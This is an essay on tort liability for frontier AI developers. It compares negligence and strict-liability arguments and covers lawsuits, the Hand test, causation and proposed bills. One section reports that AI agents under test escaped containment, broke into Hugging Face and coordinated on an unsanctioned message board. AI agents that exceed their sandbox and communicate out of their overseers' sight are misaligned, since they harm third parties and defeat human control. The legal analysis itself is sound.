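Ramakrishnan argues that courts can find a release negligent even if it is an activity-level decision. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a suit over a diet drug, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court described a drug company's duty as a continuum. Depending on the danger, the company may have to warn patients, warn them more strongly, or stop selling the drug. It breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is "too harmful to be used by anyone". Ramakrishnan also cites Lord Reid's remark in *Bolton* that cricket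 should not be played on a ground where it is too dangerous.

He accepts that judges sometimes refuse to let a jury second-guess an activity, because they doubt their own competence or defer to social norms or other branches of government. But while people accept the risks of ordinary driving, even a pointless detour, he sees no similar acceptance of releasing an AI system that may do serious harm in ways its developer can't predict. If a model steals from a stranger or encourages a child to kill himself, he doubts that many judges would keep the case from a jury. The jury would probably hear only a broad instruction about reasonable care that doesn't mention activity levels. A developer that told jurors it had released a dangerous model because it couldn't make it safer would invite punitive damages.

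### What the pending suits plead

Ramakrishnan's last piece of evidence is how developers have defended themselves so far. The first major suits over general-purpose models mostly concern chatbots and suicide, and the plaintiffs have easily named untaken precautions. Adam Raine's estate alleges that OpenAI rushed the testing of GPT-4o and that its chief executive overruled safety staff who wanted more time. First County Bank alleges in a suit filed in December 2025 that Microsoft approved the release of the same model knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

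No trial has yet tested these claims. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a chatbot, and the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related cases. Ramakrishnan found no case about a model's dangerously misaligned behavior in which the developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Each developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. In its answer to the Raine suit, for instance, OpenAI cites its testing on users' mental health, its published safety scorecard and the guardrails it built into its models.

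This is weaker evidence against Weil than it looks. He predicts that courts will ask whether a developer followed established safety practices, and will rule for developers that did. A developer that shared his view of the law would plead exactly what OpenAI pleaded. The suits also concern a danger that developers already knew about and could test for, so they show little about how a court would treat a failure that nobody foresaw.

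### Who is right about catastrophic risk

Ramakrishnan is right that courts can review a release. A developer can release a model more carefully by staging access, waiting six weeks or releasing a version without the most dangerous abilities, and a court can weigh any of these steps without asking whether the model should exist. Weil's argument applies only to the risk that remains after all such steps, which is a narrower scope than the argument suggests.

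The authorities Ramakrishnan cites are of little help with that remaining risk. A drug that is too harmful for anyone to use has no benefits worth protecting, while a frontier model may have hundreds of millions of satisfied users, and its danger may fall mostly on strangers. Under the Hand test, selling a product can be negligent even though many people benefit from it, if the harm to others is greater. The standard in *Lance* doesn't go that far. Lord Reid was speaking of a substantial risk, and he agreed that the cricket club was not liable. A 1 in a million chance of extinction isn't substantial in his sense, although its expected loss is $80 billion if extinction is valued at $80 quadrillion.

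Judges can also end a case before any jury hears it. Juries normally decide whether a defendant was careless, but judges decide whether the defendant owed a duty of care. In a no-duty ruling, the judge holds that a whole category of defendants owes no duty, often because of how liability would affect everyone else. For example, courts have ruled that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driver's licenses. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that employers owe no duty to prevent their workers from carrying Covid-19 home to their families.

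The Restatement (Third) of Torts gives judges a reason to use this power on frontier models. When a plaintiff claims that merely manufacturing a product was negligent, a comment on the Restatement's duty section allows the judge to consider competing social concerns and the groups affected in deciding whether to rule that no duty exists. Ramakrishnan himself suggests that judges may need to dismiss many AI misuse claims early, so that developers don't withhold useful abilities. A judge who accepted that advice might easily extend it to a claim that a developer should never have released a popular model.

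Courts sometimes rule against the holder of something dangerous. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), a case arising from the anthrax letters of 2001, the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory holding anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. A developer that lets thieves take a model's weights should expect similar treatment. But the plaintiff in *Stevens* claimed that the laboratory had been careless with its anthrax, not that it was negligent to have anthrax at all.

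Ramakrishnan's argument is therefore more persuasive when a model malfunctions and injures somebody, because a jury will probably hear the case and is unlikely to excuse the developer for having been surprised. Weil is more likely to be right about a careful developer that releases a useful model with a small residual chance of catastrophe. He overstates the point when he says negligence law has nothing to apply in such a case, since the developer could always take the precaution of not releasing the model. But few judges would want to decide whether a whole technology is worth its risks.

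### Unproved risks and industry custom

A developer could also avoid liability because the plaintiff bears the burden of proof. Suppose that withholding a model would cost the public $10 billion and that the plaintiff can prove $2 billion of expected harm from fraud and hacking. An expert also estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction, which amounts to an expected loss of $800 billion, but the judge excludes that estimate as unreliable. The benefits of release are then five times the provable harm, so the release is not negligent. With the expert's estimate, the harm would be about eighty times the benefits. Excluding the estimate has the same effect on the calculation as setting the risk of extinction to zero, even if the judge does not believe it is zero.

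This problem affects cheaper precautions less. If a safeguard costs $100 million and prevents a tenth of the fraud and hacking, it removes $200 million of expected loss, so it passes the Hand test without any evidence about extinction.

Custom can protect developers too. Kierans and colleagues note that American courts often judge care by an industry's customs and standards, although a custom can't excuse an unreasonable practice. Hand could reject the tug industry's custom in *The T.J. Hooper* because working radios existed. A plaintiff can use that precedent if developers have neglected an available safeguard, but not if the complaint is that no adequate safeguard exists.

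Anthropic once proposed making custom part of the legal standard. In a letter about California's SB 1047 bill, it said that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol had been weaker than best practices or relevant standards required, and if that weakness had played a material part in causing the disaster. Weil replies that AI safety is an unsolved technical problem, so the best practices may not be good enough, and the responsible course may be to hold a model back until they are. The handful of companies whose habits would define best practice are also the defendants.

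Ramakrishnan suggests a statute that would set a higher standard. A developer that wrongfully caused a catastrophe would owe extra damages if it had not used a specific safeguard that at least one comparable developer did use and that might plausibly have prevented the disaster. The most careful company would set the standard for the others. The statute would still depend on some company having found a safeguard that works.

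### Proving that the precaution would have worked

A plaintiff who proves that a developer was careless must also prove that the carelessness caused the injury. A claim can therefore fail even when the developer was clearly negligent under the Hand test. Suppose a flaw gives a model a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 billion accident. Another month of testing would cost $500,000 and have a 1 in 10 chance of finding the flaw. The testing would reduce the expected loss by $1 million, so skipping it is negligent. But if the accident happens, the plaintiff ordinarily has to show that the testing would probably have prevented it. The chance of that was only 10 percent, so the developer would ordinarily owe nothing.

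Many AI safety precautions each remove a small part of a risk, so this obstacle could protect many careless developers. A plaintiff could overcome it by showing that the developer skipped several tests that together would probably have found the flaw. Weil thinks even this is hard, because AI models are too opaque for anyone to trace how an untested flaw led to the harmful behavior.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rule when it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. For instance, if a manufacturer gave no warning, many courts presume that the user would have followed one. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain made no attempt to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. The defendant had to pay full damages, although nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor. Judge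 Guido Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), holding that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

These cases would help plaintiffs most where the effect of a precaution is unknown. Nobody could say what the sailor's chances were, so the court could give his family the benefit of the doubt. If a plaintiff's expert testifies that another month of testing had a 10 percent chance of preventing the harm, the court has less doubt to resolve in the plaintiff's favor. Plaintiffs could therefore lose on causation because of the same numbers they need for the Hand test.

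### The Hugging Face intrusion

In an attack lasting from July 11 to 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* puts the number of agents in the attack at 700. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board.

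The case closely resembles van der Merwe and colleagues' example of a worm escaping from a developer's test environment. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* explains that the main federal hacking statute requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face. Negligence may fit better, because OpenAI chose to switch off its safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous behavior, and to run models with hacking abilities in an environment that failed to contain them.

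These facts suggest four precautions. The figures in the table are invented. They assume that a break-in would cost outsiders $20 million and that, before the test began, its probability was 5 percent. Each row assumes that the developer has already taken any worthwhile precaution listed above it.

| Untaken precaution | Added cost | Chance of a break-in | Expected loss removed | Negligent to skip? |
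|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the test machines from the internet | $200,000 | falls from 5% to 1% | $800,000 | Yes |
| Watch the agents' messages and stop the test if they organize | $50,000 | falls from 1% to 0.5% | $100,000 | Yes |
| Leave the classifiers on | $2 million | falls from 0.5% to 0.3% | $40,000 | No |
| Cancel the test | $10 million | falls from 0.5% to zero | $100,000 | No |

Leaving the classifiers on is a heavy burden because the test would no longer show what the model can do without them. Canceling the test is a heavier one, since the developer would then have to release or withhold the model without knowing how well it can hack. If a court also counted a small reduction in extinction risk, the result in the third row could change. If extinction is valued as an $80 quadrillion loss, lowering its risk by one in ten billion is worth $8 million. The result in the fourth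 row is harder to change this way, because giving up the test might make a later catastrophe more likely.

The first two precautions are inexpensive, familiar to security engineers and justified by the ordinary costs of a break-in. A court could assess them without deciding how to treat tiny probabilities or whether frontier models should exist. The intrusion therefore looks like a routine negligence case on the question of breach, and Weil's second premise does not apply to it.

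Duty would be a bigger obstacle for Hugging Face. Negligence law protects people mainly against physical injury and property damage. It imposes a duty to avoid purely economic losses only in narrow circumstances, and a break-in that exposes data and forces a costly investigation may cause only economic losses. Ramakrishnan calls gaps like this a "remedial black-hole problem" and proposes that courts fill them by borrowing from criminal law and the law of intentional wrongs. A developer would then owe a duty to take care that its agents don't do anything that would be a crime if a person did it, such as hacking.

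eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes Weil's comparison with a human employee. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face's systems, he writes, the company would be liable for what the employee did. The same article reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company would not pursue legal action, although he wants policymakers to think about the legal framework for this kind of risk. Public officials may still act. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident.

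### Strict liability instead of a calculation

Strict liability would let a court skip most of these questions. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which is necessary for tunnels and mines but may throw debris somewhere unexpected however careful the crew is. American courts call such activities abnormally dangerous and apply strict liability to them. The plaintiff still has to prove the harm and its cause, but the court doesn't need to know the burden of any precaution or how likely the accident seemed beforehand.

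In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published a model bill that would apply this rule to frontier AI. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that proving negligence is "an impossible burden" for victims when a few companies keep their design, training and safety decisions to themselves. Under the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following:

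- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure or of similarly vital assets

Deaths and injuries from all of one developer's models over twelve months would count together. Businesses that only use or resell a model would be exempt. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes. The developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted unexpectedly.

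The careful developer in Weil's argument would therefore have to pay damages. The developer would decide whether a release was worth the risk, which Weil considers a great advantage because nobody else has to agree on the risk in advance. But a developer's care would then depend on its own estimate of the risk. For a possible $100 billion disaster, a developer that puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 expects to pay $100 million, while one that puts it at 1 in a million expects to pay $100,000. The second will spend much less on safety and may well be the one that is mistaken.

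The bill preserves negligence law and would leave most near misses to it. It would probably cover the Hugging Face intrusion only if a court found that the intrusion had disrupted critical infrastructure or a similarly vital asset. The bill also would not solve the problem that nobody can sue after extinction. A state attorney general could ask for an injunction, but the bill has no rule for when a release becomes unlawful, so it is unclear what a judge could forbid before any harm occurred.

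### Ramakrishnan's objections

Ramakrishnan objects that a general strict liability rule might suppress benefits and would also cover too much. If a model taught programming so well that a beginner learned to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, its developer would have to pay for the theft. Limiting the rule to abnormally dangerous abilities would require courts to define them. The ability to attack a power grid without human help surely qualifies, but it is less clear whether the ability to find flaws in complicated code, or in simple code, should count. He thinks a court could draw the line sensibly only by comparing each ability's risks with the reasons for releasing a model that has it, which is what negligence law already does. The model bill mostly avoids this difficulty by applying only after a catastrophe, when the AI's abilities are already apparent.

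Courts would struggle to adopt such a rule without a statute. Under the Third Restatement, an activity in common use can't be abnormally dangerous, and courts have generally not applied the rule to companies that sell dangerous things for others to use. As more companies build models with dangerous abilities, courts will find it harder to call the activity uncommon.

His objection about bankruptcy matters most for catastrophes. Suppose a developer has $500 billion in assets and can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but the safer release would cause $1 trillion of damage and the riskier, more profitable one $5 trillion. Under strict liability the developer expects to lose $5 billion either way, so it chooses the riskier release. Under negligence, a jury might excuse the safer release half the time and the riskier one a tenth of the time. The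 expected losses would then be $2.5 billion and $4.5 billion, so the developer would choose the safer release unless the riskier one earned over $2 billion more.

The model bill preserves negligence claims alongside strict liability, but that would not restore this incentive, because a company that will lose everything under strict liability gains little by proving it was careful. But the example holds the chance of disaster fixed. Strict liability rewards a developer for making a disaster less likely, since halving the chance saves it $2.5 billion whether or not a jury would have noticed the improvement.

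Ramakrishnan also worries about evidence. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can keep records of how people use it, but anyone can run published weights in private. Victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to prove that the attacker had used a model with published weights, so fear of liability could push a developer toward publishing weights, the riskier kind of release. This temptation also exists under negligence, but a jury can then count that choice against the developer, whereas the choice would matter much less under strict liability.

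### A rule for malfunctions

Ramakrishnan would rather make negligence easier to prove. Under his malfunction rule, a plaintiff who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could go to the jury with no other evidence of carelessness. Courts might define a malfunction as conduct that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, or that violates clear expectations of safety. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful.

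The rule extends the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from an accident of a kind that ordinarily results from negligence. Anat Lior, a law professor whom Axios quotes, reasons similarly that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the event without examining the car's data.

The malfunction rule would help plaintiffs who can't find an expert. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent testers of frontier models used to work for the developers, depend on them for access and probably still hold shares in them. He considers the objection that plaintiffs who don't have to prove fault will uncover less about how a company behaved. He answers that they will still look for misconduct because it can increase their damages, and that it is arguably unfair to make somebody with a good claim pay for an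 investigation that benefits the public.

Weil helped design a stricter Rhode Island bill, SB 358, based on a similar idea. The bill would hold an AI system's original developer liable, however careful it had been, if the system did something that would be a legal wrong for a human and neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, the developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

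The malfunction rule would let a plaintiff win without naming an untaken precaution, so it removes Weil's first premise. But a malfunction is evidence of carelessness only to the extent that careful developers' models malfunction less often. Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are careless. If 1 percent of the careful developers' models malfunction and 9 percent of the careless developers' models do, there is a 90 percent chance that a malfunctioning model came from a careless developer. If the rates are 4 percent and 6 percent, the chance is only 60 percent. For failures that no known precaution would prevent, the two rates would be equal, and a malfunction would not be evidence about the developer's care. A jury that understood this would clear the careful developer, and the victims would bear the loss.
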